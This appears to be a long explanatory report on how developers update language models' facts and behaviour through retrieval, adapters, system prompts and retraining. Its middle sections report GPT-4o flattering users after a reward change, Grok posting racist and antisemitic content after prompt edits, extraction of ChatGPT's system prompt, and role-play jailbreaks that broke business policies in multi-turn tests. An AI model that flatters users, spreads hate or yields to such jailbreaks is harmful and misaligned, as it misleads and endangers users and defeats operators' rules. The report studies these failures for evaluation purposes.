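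Wording had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but gave it in 95 percent of cases when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The phrase "of course" may suggest common knowledge, but a user could easily write something similar without meaning to change which source the model uses. Adding a passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim made every model follow the supplied text more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points. Irrelevant text had unpredictable effects. A paragraph about plant cells raised one Pythia model's use of the supplied capital from 29 to 93 percent and lowered a Ministral model's by 39 points.

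These results suggest that developers should insert a full report of the final instead of a bare sentence, and test the override again whenever the prompt template changes. They are weaker evidence of how often a real update would fail. The supplied capitals were wrong, so a model that answered "Warsaw" was giving the user correct information. Developers also want models to resist false statements that attackers plant in web pages. The tests used plain text without the usual chatbot formatting and limited answers to ten tokens, which left reasoning models no room to weigh the two sources.

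Larger commercial models have the same problem. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models that were told to answer only from a given passage. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's own knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. When told instead to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 when the passage made an implausible contrary claim and only 33.7 when the contrary claim was plausible. Telling the model which source to use therefore had limited effect. Plausibility helps real updates, such as Spain's victory, and convincing false reports equally, so the quality of the store matters more as models become more likely to follow it.

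### When the weights contain both champions

A model trained in late 2026 may have learned about Spain's victory and still answer "Argentina", because its training data contains almost four years of articles about Argentina as champions and only a few months about Spain. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of error in four open models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion weights and had not been trained to act as chatbots. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 8,746 cases in which one person had replaced another as head of state or government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach.

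For each case, they asked the model who holds the office, first without a date and then with one from the new holder's term ("As of 2024, …"), and compared the probabilities of the old and new names each time. They counted a conflict if the model favored the old name without the date and the new name with it. They also required the new name to have a reasonably high probability with the date, to make sure the model had learned it.

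Conflicts made up 4 to 10 percent of the cases in which a model could produce the new name. When given no date, all four models favored the old name in slightly more than half of the 8,746 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, 596 cases counted as conflicts, roughly one in eight of those in which it favored the old name, so most of its outdated answers did not meet the test for a known but neglected fact.

To find out where the old name gains its advantage, Hossain and colleagues used a technique called activation patching:

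1. They ran the model on the dated question and recorded its internal representation at one layer, at the last token of the prompt.
2. They ran the model on the undated question and replaced the representation at the same point with the recorded one.
3. They checked whether the model now favored the new name.

At the most effective layer, this flipped 72 to 85 percent of the conflicts. That layer was in the upper part of each model, such as the 23rd of 28 or the 31st of 32. The weights had not changed, so they must already have contained the new name, and the information added by the date was enough to make the model produce it.

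Activation patching is a research tool that requires access to the model's internals, but a developer can get much of the benefit by adding a few words to the prompt. Putting a year from the new holder's term before the question recovered the new name in 61 to 81 percent of conflicts, while an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact recovered it in only 15 to 42 percent. A specific date apparently helps more than the word "current", and software can add today's date to every question.

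These percentages cover only questions that the team had already identified as conflicts. The team's attempt to detect conflicts automatically performed close to guessing, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.66. The experiment also compared the probabilities of two names it supplied, the old and the new. When the models wrote freely, none of the interventions consistently produced the new name. Adding a date to the prompt is therefore an easy supplement to search, but it can't help with anything that happened after training.

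### Looking up the value instead of reading about it

With ordinary retrieval, a model can still answer from its memory instead of the supplied text. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) mostly prevent this by taking values from a knowledge base, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Paris, population, 2,047,602". They trained models on 36,929 artificial paragraphs to write a special query just before stating such a fact. Software then pauses the model, looks up the value, inserts it into the sentence and lets the model continue.

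To test changed facts, the team chose 400 subjects from YAGO, a knowledge base with 109 million facts, and replaced each one's facts with those of another subject of the same type. For example, Paris could receive London's population and area. They then asked 1,072 questions whose correct answers followed from the altered knowledge base. For comparison, they gave an ordinary model the altered entries about the right subject in its prompt, so the search could not fail. Both systems used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights.

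| How much people read about the subject on Wikipedia | KARLA | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Least popular quarter | 97.3% | 89.1% |
| Second quarter | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Third quarter | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Most popular quarter | 95.6% | 77.8% |
| All subjects | 96.1% | 87.3% |

Ordinary retrieval did worst on famous subjects, about which the model had presumably learned the most. Sometimes the model ignored the supplied entry and gave the real value, and sometimes it gave a value that was neither in the entry nor true. The World Cup is a famous subject, so if the search found the new result 95 percent of the time and the model used it 77.8 percent of the time, only about 74 percent of answers would be right. This estimate may be too low, because a Spanish victory is much more plausible than Paris having London's population, and Sun and colleagues found that models follow plausible text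 more readily. Crespin and colleagues also warn that the 87.3 percent depends on the prompt's wording.

They also tried writing the altered facts into the weights by fine-tuning models on questions and answers about them, then tested the models on the same facts with differently worded questions. Larger models learned faster, but all needed hundreds of update steps to approach acceptable accuracy. KARLA also needs training, but only once, before any fact changes, and each fact can then be changed by editing one entry.

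KARLA also has weaknesses. If the knowledge base contains several values for a query, the software picks one at random. A knowledge base that lists both Argentina and Spain as World Cup winners could return either, unless it records separately who holds the title now. The model can use only the kinds of relation it saw in training, 99 for YAGO, and the software can confuse subjects with similar names. When a lookup finds nothing, the model relies on its weights. The 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on questions about obscure subjects dropped from 80.9 to 24.7 percent when every lookup failed.

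### A user who now prefers Seattle

An assistant that remembers its users faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a user says in the spring that she prefers Boston, then later decides she prefers Seattle. The assistant should now recommend Seattle but still be able to say what she preferred in the spring. The answer is only in her own conversations, so training data about the wider world cannot help.

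*Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tried to store such changes in adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that a developer trains while the main model stays frozen. The adapter received the current time as 31 numbers and no text about the user, so it had to contain both cities and the date of the change. This approach would make prompts very short and remove the need for a search. An early version recalled 92 of 100 invented facts, which showed that an adapter can store this kind of information.

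The main test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, and 62 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair concerned the same preference or fact, one before it changed and the other after. The relevant fact was always seven days old, an interval the team had left out of training, so the adapter could not succeed by memorizing answers for particular times. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

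| Method | Pairs correct, of 62 | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter (two designs) | 0 | 5 |
| Full dated history in the prompt | 59 | 1,734 |
| Retrieval of four dated records | 62 | 144 |

Retrieval had considerable help. The software told the model which day the question was about and removed all records written after that day. An earlier test on 75 pairs shows how much this filter contributed. It used times that had appeared in the adapters' training, and a simple text match to score the answers:

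| Method | Right before the change | Right after the change | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, all records | 11% | 89% | 9% |
| Retrieval, later records removed | 88% | 92% | 88% |
| Full history, all records | 31% | 87% | 25% |
| Full history, later records removed | 89% | 92% | 89% |
| Adapter (better design) | 81% | 41% | 33% |

Without the filter, the model usually gave the newer preference even when the question was about the past. This matters little if an assistant only needs to know what its user wants today, but the filter is essential for questions about an earlier time, such as why the assistant booked a hotel in Boston in March. The adapter, by contrast, did better on the old preference than on the new one.

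The evidence is limited. The 62 pairs come from three training runs on invented facts, the main test covered only one model and one interval, and no independent human reviewer checked the grading. A score of zero out of 62 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. The task was also demanding, because the weights had to keep two versions of a fact and select one according to the time.

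Replacing a fact is easier. In a separate experiment, Siavoshian and colleagues wrote new versions of well-known facts into an adapter, and the model favored the new version in 96 to 100 percent of cases. The edits also affected unrelated facts, and the model's score for preserving them fell from 0.87 to 0.80. That is a considerable side effect for a single correction, and editing an entry in a retrieval store avoids it.

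### Old entries beside new ones

Memory systems often add new statements without deleting the old ones. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage this causes. They used a list of 455 numbered statements and told two models that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For 74 questions, the list contained both an old and a new answer. The models received four statements with each question. One version included the new answer and three unrelated statements, and the other included both answers and two unrelated statements.

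Both models answered every question correctly when the prompt contained only the new answer. Adding the old answer lowered accuracy to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B, and all the new errors repeated the old answer. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions from 45 to 32 percent, although the new statement was in the prompt every time.

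This test favored the old answers, because many of them matched real knowledge while the new ones were invented. For example, one pair of statements first correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then replaces him with Thomas Kyd. The models therefore had to override both the old entry and what they had learned in training. In the test with Boston and Seattle, where the weights contained nothing about the user, an even smaller model named the newer preference 89 percent of the time with both records available. The two experiments differ in other ways, such as one using dates and the other statement numbers, but the comparison suggests that outdated entries do the most harm when the weights support them, as they would with an old article about Argentina's title.

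Poikarayil and colleagues recommend retiring outdated entries or labeling them as inactive. The software must first detect that an entry is outdated, which is difficult if the user never says so. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such scenarios for *STALE*. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. An assistant should then stop suggesting the bicycle, even though the user has not mentioned commuting again.

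LightMem, the best existing memory system that Chao and colleagues tested, compared each new statement with the three most similar stored entries. The outdated entry was among them in 60.5 percent of cases, but LightMem selected only 3.3 percent of these outdated entries for an update. Without an update, the old and new information remained side by side. Their own prototype examines older entries whenever new information arrives and marks them as active, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model in both cases, overall accuracy was 8.7 percent without a memory system and 68.0 percent with the prototype. The prototype correctly handled only 32 to 43 percent of everyday requests that mentioned neither the old nor the new situation, such as a request for a commuting plan.

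The user's question can also lead the model back to an outdated fact. When asked directly whether an earlier statement was still true, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92 percent of the simpler changes. When a request was based on the old situation, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day, the model objected in only 30 percent of cases. Someone who asks how Argentina will defend their title in 2030 similarly assumes that Argentina still holds it.

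### When the change is only implied

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested changed preferences over a longer period, using six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users, about 163,000 tokens per user. One user likes to discuss philosophy through probing questions, but prefers direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. She mentions the new job but does not state the new preference. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose the most suitable of five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

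The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from random guessing, which was possible because the team kept only questions that five models, some of them also among the 25, had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. When they made a mistake, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly. The old preference has a consistent but small effect, and most of the difficulty is in working out what a user wants from a long history, whether or not the preference has changed.

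Retrieving only the ten messages that best matched the question lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1 percent to between 40 and 43 percent, depending on the search method. A search by shared words found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of the questions, less than the 22.1 percent expected from picking messages at random. A conversation about a new job has little in common with a question about being liked, so the search is unlikely to select it.

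Search is only part of the problem. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, and the models scored 27 and 58 percent. When the team added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose to 49 and 69 percent. A plain statement from the user therefore helps more than any search method in the study.

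After a major event, an assistant could ask whether the user's preferences have changed, and data from real people supports asking rather than guessing. Researchers followed 160 participants for 13 weeks and compared their preferences before and after events the participants had planned. Only 17.5 percent of the events led to large changes in several related preferences, so an assistant that assumed a new preference after every new job or move would usually be wrong.

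### Checking the store and the answer

A retrieval store is much easier to check than a model's weights, because checking it doesn't require the training record or a statistical test. An auditor can open the entry on the World Cup, see when someone last changed it and confirm that no entry still names Argentina as the current champions. A user can check her own saved preferences the same way if the assistant shows them to her.

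This inspection covers only the first step of the override. To test whether the model uses the store, an auditor can change an entry in a test copy and repeat the question, much as KARLA did with its 400 subjects. If the answer stays the same, it came from somewhere else, most likely the weights. A link to a source is weaker evidence, since a model can cite a page about the final and still answer from its weights. KARLA simplifies the check because its software marks every value it inserts, and anyone with access to the knowledge base can trace that value to its entry. The software also marks failed lookups, after which the model relies on its weights.

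Deleting an entry is just as easy to confirm, but other entries may contain the same information. An assistant that has stored the fact that a user cycles to work may also have saved her interest in bicycle gear and a summary of the conversation. If she deletes only the first entry, the assistant can infer from the others that she cycles to work. To delete them together, the provider would have to record which conversation each entry came from.

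Since the override leaves the weights unchanged, a model from early 2026 will probably answer "Argentina" again if an auditor switches off the search. An outdated sports result does little harm, and a historian may want the old answer. It would matter more if Marta Lindgren's address came back the same way. Preferences can also end up in the weights if a provider trains later models on its users' chats. The user could then delete Boston from the assistant's memory, but the next model could still bring it up, and she would have no entry there to inspect or delete.

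## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: patching behavior through the system prompt

A searchable store can supply new facts, such as the name of the latest World Cup champion, but it is little help in changing how a model behaves across all conversations. The fastest way to do that is to change the system prompt. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and then replaced the model itself within about two days.

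### From release to rollback

The update was for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI calls this behavior sycophancy and already discouraged it in its specification, the Model Spec, so it needed the model to follow an existing rule.

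OpenAI traces the problem to the last stage of training. The model writes answers, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In simplified form, the score is a sum of several reward signals:

total score = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ

Each r is one signal, such as whether the answer is correct or follows the Model Spec, and each c is that signal's weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As a hypothetical example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has c = 1 and the ratings have c = 0.5, the honest answer scores 0.05 higher overall. If the ratings have c = 0.7 instead, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes had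 together weakened the main signal, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
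| Thursday, 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday, 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to the earlier version of GPT-4o |
| Tuesday, 29 April | The earlier version is back, and OpenAI publishes its first statement |

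### A patch for a fault in the weights

OpenAI did not publish the two system prompts, but a user had extracted both from ChatGPT. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt contained the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking," and the new one contained "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

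An OpenAI employee announced the change as an "antidote" to a system message with unintended effects. Willison noted in an update that OpenAI later confirmed that the old line had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

 

The first explanation therefore attributed the fault to the prompt when it was in the weights. OpenAI took two days to recognize the problem and only hours to issue a patch, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a faster remedy. The patch was still useful because returning to the earlier model took around 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

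It is unclear whether the patch would have been enough. OpenAI intended it to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but neither post-mortem includes data on how often the model flattered users before and after the change. From Monday on, more and more users had the earlier model, so their experience is little evidence of how well the patch worked. OpenAI evidently did not want to rely on the patch, but that does not prove the patch failed.

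Going back to an earlier model removes everything the update added to the weights, including the unwanted behavior. The developer also knows from months of use how the old version behaves. But OpenAI lost the update's intended improvements, such as fresher data. A rollback can't add a rule that the earlier model never followed, and it removes withdrawn data only if that data first entered training with the update. If the earlier GPT-4o had already learned Marta Lindgren's address, returning to it would not have removed the address.

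### Grok: when the system prompt was the cause

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changes to the system prompt caused the bad behavior. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), one user asked about a picture of a dog and received a long reply about killings of white farmers. When users complained, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject.

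xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and restored the previous version. The person responsible had got around the company's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and public system prompts.

A second failure followed within two months. Late on 7 July, xAI changed some of the software that supplies Grok's instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies the next evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). To find the cause, the company ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see whether the problem goes away, and identified three lines in the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who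 are politically correct", and the others were instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. Together they led Grok to continue the hate speech it found in a thread. xAI removed the outdated code that had inserted them.

These lines do not look much more dangerous than the old ChatGPT line about matching the user's vibe, which OpenAI found harmless, so a developer can't judge a line's effect just by reading it. The effect also depends on the model. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the prompt would not push other companies' models into racism, and that xAI's looser approach to safety must have contributed.

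Changing a model's weights takes a training run, and OpenAI normally tests the result before release. But anyone who can edit the system prompt can change the behavior of the whole service within minutes, for better or worse, and the May incident shows that one employee may be enough. Developers should therefore test a new line in the prompt as carefully as a new model, including in conversations unrelated to the line's subject.

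Removing a bad line doesn't always restore the old behavior either. In February 2025, xAI removed an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of misinformation, but The Decoder found that Grok's answers remained softer than before. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism at all, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or some other control may explain the difference.

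xAI continued to use patches after the July incident. Users who asked the new Grok 4 for its surname could still get "MechaHitler", because the model searched the web and found reports of the scandal. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching in such cases, and later extended it with the words "even when asked". The first version had apparently left a gap for users who explicitly requested a search.

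### A fact from June 2026

A system prompt can also supply facts newer than the model's training data. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company's page of system prompts for one of its current models, includes a notice about two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 has reliable knowledge only up to the end of May 2026. Anthropic released the two models on 9 June, suspended access three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July.

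The prompt for Opus 5 gives these dates and says that the model knows about the events "only from this notice". It instructs the model to confirm the suspension if a user asks, and to check for newer information when it can search. Without the notice, the model might have told users who asked about the suspension that it never happened. Anthropic included the notice in the first published prompt for Opus 5, dated 24 July, and kept it in the versions of 30 October and 9 November.

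The system prompt is included in every conversation, so the model doesn't need a search to find a fact placed there, as it would with a searchable store. But the model also has to process that fact in unrelated conversations, such as those about cooking or homework. This approach is practical for a few facts that many users are likely to ask about, but not for every changed officeholder or retracted paper.

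Anthropic also uses the prompt to stop the model from relying on its weights. The October version added a rule about over-the-counter medicine for children. If the model can't find the product's label through a web search, it should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor instead of giving a dose from memory.

### Custom rules under pressure

The GPT-4o episode did not show how well a model follows a rule that exists only in its prompt. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the kind of rule a business might set. A school, for example, might want an assistant that never edits students' essays, although most chatbots readily edit them.

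The team used GPT-4.1 to write 300 policies for organizations in 30 industries, then selected 1,100 prohibitions that an evaluator could check from the conversation alone. They put each policy in the system prompt and tested six models in three ways:

- a single request for something the policy prohibits;
- an ordinary conversation, in which two to four permitted requests come before the prohibited one;
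- an adversarial conversation of up to seven turns, in which other AI models plan a strategy and adapt it to the replies.

GPT-4.1 also graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5, which meant an explicit violation, counted as a failure. The table gives failure rates in percent and includes the rate for a single request without the policy for comparison.

| Model | Single request, no policy | Single request | Ordinary conversation | Adversarial conversation |
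|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 84.4 |

A few lines of text prevented most violations when users asked directly. A short, friendly conversation before the request made little difference except with Llama 3.1 8B. Determined users caused violations much more often, especially when they used role-play or disguised their requests as routine paperwork.

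The last column overstates how often a single attempt succeeds, because the attackers tried five strategies for each rule and the team counted a rule as broken if any of them worked. For GPT-4o, the success rate per attempt is between 5 percent, if only one strategy worked for each broken rule, and 25 percent, if all five did. The grading is also uncertain, because on a small sample of GPT-4o's adversarial conversations, two human reviewers agreed with each other considerably more than with GPT-4.1's grades.

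An ordinary safety filter would have missed nearly all of these violations. A model that detects harmful content such as violence and abuse flagged at most 0.4 percent of the answers, even when the system prompt contained no policy. Editing an essay is generally harmless and is wrong only under that school's rules.

### Rules in long conversations

ChatGPT users can talk to the model for hours, so a rule also has to last. A model calculates each new word from all the text so far, using a mechanism called attention that gives every earlier token a share of influence. If all tokens had equal influence, the system prompt's share would be

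share = prompt tokens / (prompt tokens + conversation tokens)

If a model treated all tokens equally, a 5,000-token prompt would have half the influence after 5,000 tokens of conversation and a tenth after 45,000. Real models do not treat all tokens equally, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers suspected that declining attention to the prompt contributed.

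Models may also drift toward the behavior they learned in training. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers gave three models a cold or a sarcastic persona and followed them for 100 turns. The cold personas became warmer in all three models, and the sarcastic ones became less hostile, though much less so in Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's patch, which asked a model trained toward flattery to be direct, might have weakened in the same way during the long personal conversations where flattery can do the most harm.

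In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) examined whether models lose such rules or just stop following them. In each test, the user set a lasting rule at the start, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. The user then asked related questions that made the rule harder to keep, without repeating the rule. Zhu and Yuan checked 125 answers from each of seven models, between the third and the twelfth turn. An answer passed only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked.

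| Model | Passed, all turns | Turn 3 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% |

Conversation length mattered less than the choice of model. Across all seven models, the pass rate was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro already failed more than a third of the tests at turn 3, so most of its failures cannot be due to a long conversation.

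For each of the 79 failures, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to state the rule. It could do so in 70 cases, or 88.6 percent. In those cases the model could still access the rule but did not follow it, which a simple loss of attention does not explain well. In a further test, the other six models followed numerical rules in 19 of 24 cases at turn 50, although they could always restate the rule. All five failures involved counting something in the answer, which models may also get wrong in a short conversation.

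Repeating the rule before each answer restored 62 percent of the lost compliance and used 13 percent more tokens. According to its published prompts, Anthropic may similarly attach a reminder to a user's message to help Claude keep its instructions in long conversations. But reminders can become outdated too. When users changed a rule and the software kept repeating the old one, the models followed the old rule in 74.3 percent of cases. They never did so once the researchers updated the reminder.

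These tests are only indirect evidence about system prompts, because the user set the rule, and models may treat a developer's instruction differently. Each test also involved one rule at a time, while the prompt for Opus 5 contains dozens.

Tests with several rules give much lower scores. *ComplexIF* (November 2026), a benchmark, combines many requirements over several turns. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all of them in 48.4 percent of the tasks that software could check, and the average was 25.1 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had come last in Zhu and Yuan's test, so a developer can't rely on a general ranking and has to test its own patch on its own model.

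### Reading the prompt

A published system prompt is easier to check than any change to the weights, because anyone can read it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as publishing theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as disclosing nothing for their most advanced systems.

Anthropic dates each version of its published system prompts, so readers can see what has changed. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 had a long new section against reproducing lyrics and drawing copyrighted characters. The section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence. The published prompts for Opus 5 from October and November do not contain the section, so a patch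 for one model may not cover another from the same company.

A published system prompt may not be the one in use. xAI had promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts, but the lines it blamed in July had never appeared in the public collection, which employees updated by hand. Before xAI explained the incident, Willison had studied the published prompt and suspected a different line. Anthropic's published prompts also omit the instructions for individual features and tools, as well as the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two of the company's agent products.

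Users can ask a chatbot to reveal its prompt, as someone did with ChatGPT in April 2025, but the model might leave out parts or invent them. An auditor with access to the provider's servers could get better evidence by comparing the published prompt with what the software sends to the model in a random sample of conversations.

A model may not obey even the right prompt. Zhu and Yuan's results also mean that a chatbot's correct description of a rule is poor evidence that it follows the rule. Willison tried one of the new copyright instructions by asking for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead. Both the request and the axolotl came from an example in the prompt, so the test is weak evidence of how Claude would handle other characters. As with an output filter, outsiders have to test many different requests to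 find out whether a patch works.

### Customers and downloaded models

A system-prompt patch affects only the service whose prompt the developer changes. Many businesses use models through an API, which lets their own software send text to the model. These businesses write their own system prompts, and Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to its apps' prompts do not apply to the API. A pharmacy that builds an assistant on Opus 5 therefore does not receive the rule about children's medicine and has to write its own.

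When a developer adds undocumented text to its customers' requests, it creates another problem for verification, because customers cannot see everything that controls their own product. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, without supplying it, and got the right answer. OpenAI had apparently inserted the date, and possibly other instructions, without documenting this.

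When people download a model's weights, the developer has no control over the prompt they use. The user or the hosting company decides what it contains, as the Future of Life Institute noted of Meta's and DeepSeek's models in July 2025. In Varshney and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, explicitly broke the rule in 11.3 percent of answers without the policy and in 1.8 percent with it. If the developer in Lindgren's case put its ban on giving out private addresses only in its own chatbot's prompt, anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the ban out.

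## A rewritten policy: realigning a model trained on the old one

A developer that wants a new rule to apply wherever its model runs has to train the rule into the weights instead of adding it to a system prompt. The weights already reflect the old policy, which the model learned from thousands of rated answers.

### From written rules to training examples

A specification shapes a model mainly through examples. People or other models compare answers against the written rules, or write new answers that follow them, and the developer trains its model on the results. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank answers, as Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Anthropic wrote the document primarily for Claude, while OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that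 a model may not have access to its specification while answering.

Much of this training uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a question, an answer that the rater preferred and an answer that the rater rejected. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to keep updating language models, describe two common methods. One first trains a separate reward model to predict the ratings, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and minimizes

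−log σ(β · Δ(preferred, rejected))

where Δ(a, b) = log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))

Here p is an answer's current probability and p₀ is its probability before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The result gets smaller as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

This calculation doesn't use the rule behind the rating. After the developer rewrites the rule, the old pair still ranks the old answer higher, and a model trained on that pair still favors that answer.

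### Four revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several recent revisions:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | New style for refusals; principles for agents that take actions in the world |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on self-harm extended to delusions and mania; new section on users' ties to other people |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
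| 18 August 2026 | New section on being clear about capabilities and limits; outdated guidance for older models removed |

The September change to refusals shows how a revision can reverse old ratings. The earlier wording, quoted in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), asked for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and a statement that the assistant cannot help. The new style, called safe completion, aims for more helpful and transparent answers near a safety boundary. A rater comparing "Sorry, I can't help with that" with a longer reply that explained the limit and offered safe information would usually prefer the short reply under the old wording and the longer one under the new.

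Models trained before a revision can stay in use long after it. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, through three of the four revisions, and left it available through the API after that. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and gives four reasons:

- training may lag behind the latest revision;
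- training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec;
- no training covers every situation that users create;
- a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behavior it expects to reach within about three months, but the post sets no deadline for updating existing models to match. Sometimes OpenAI changes a model before it revises the Spec. It updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to recognize distress better, more than three weeks before it expanded the Spec's guidance on mental health. The date of a Spec revision is therefore a poor guide to when a model's behavior changed.

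Anthropic made a larger change in January 2026, when it replaced its whole constitution. According to Nolan (2026), the company moved from a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist answer, to explaining why Claude should act in certain ways. Explaining the reasons may help a model with questions that no example covered, but it could also make later revisions harder to contain, because one reason can support many rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the document, and its *Claude's Constitution* says that some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit the constitution.

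### Sorting old ratings under a new policy

The thorough way to apply a new policy is to have people rate everything again and retrain on the results. This is slow and expensive, and raters may interpret the new rules differently. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing the old pairs with a method called TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation). A revised version appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

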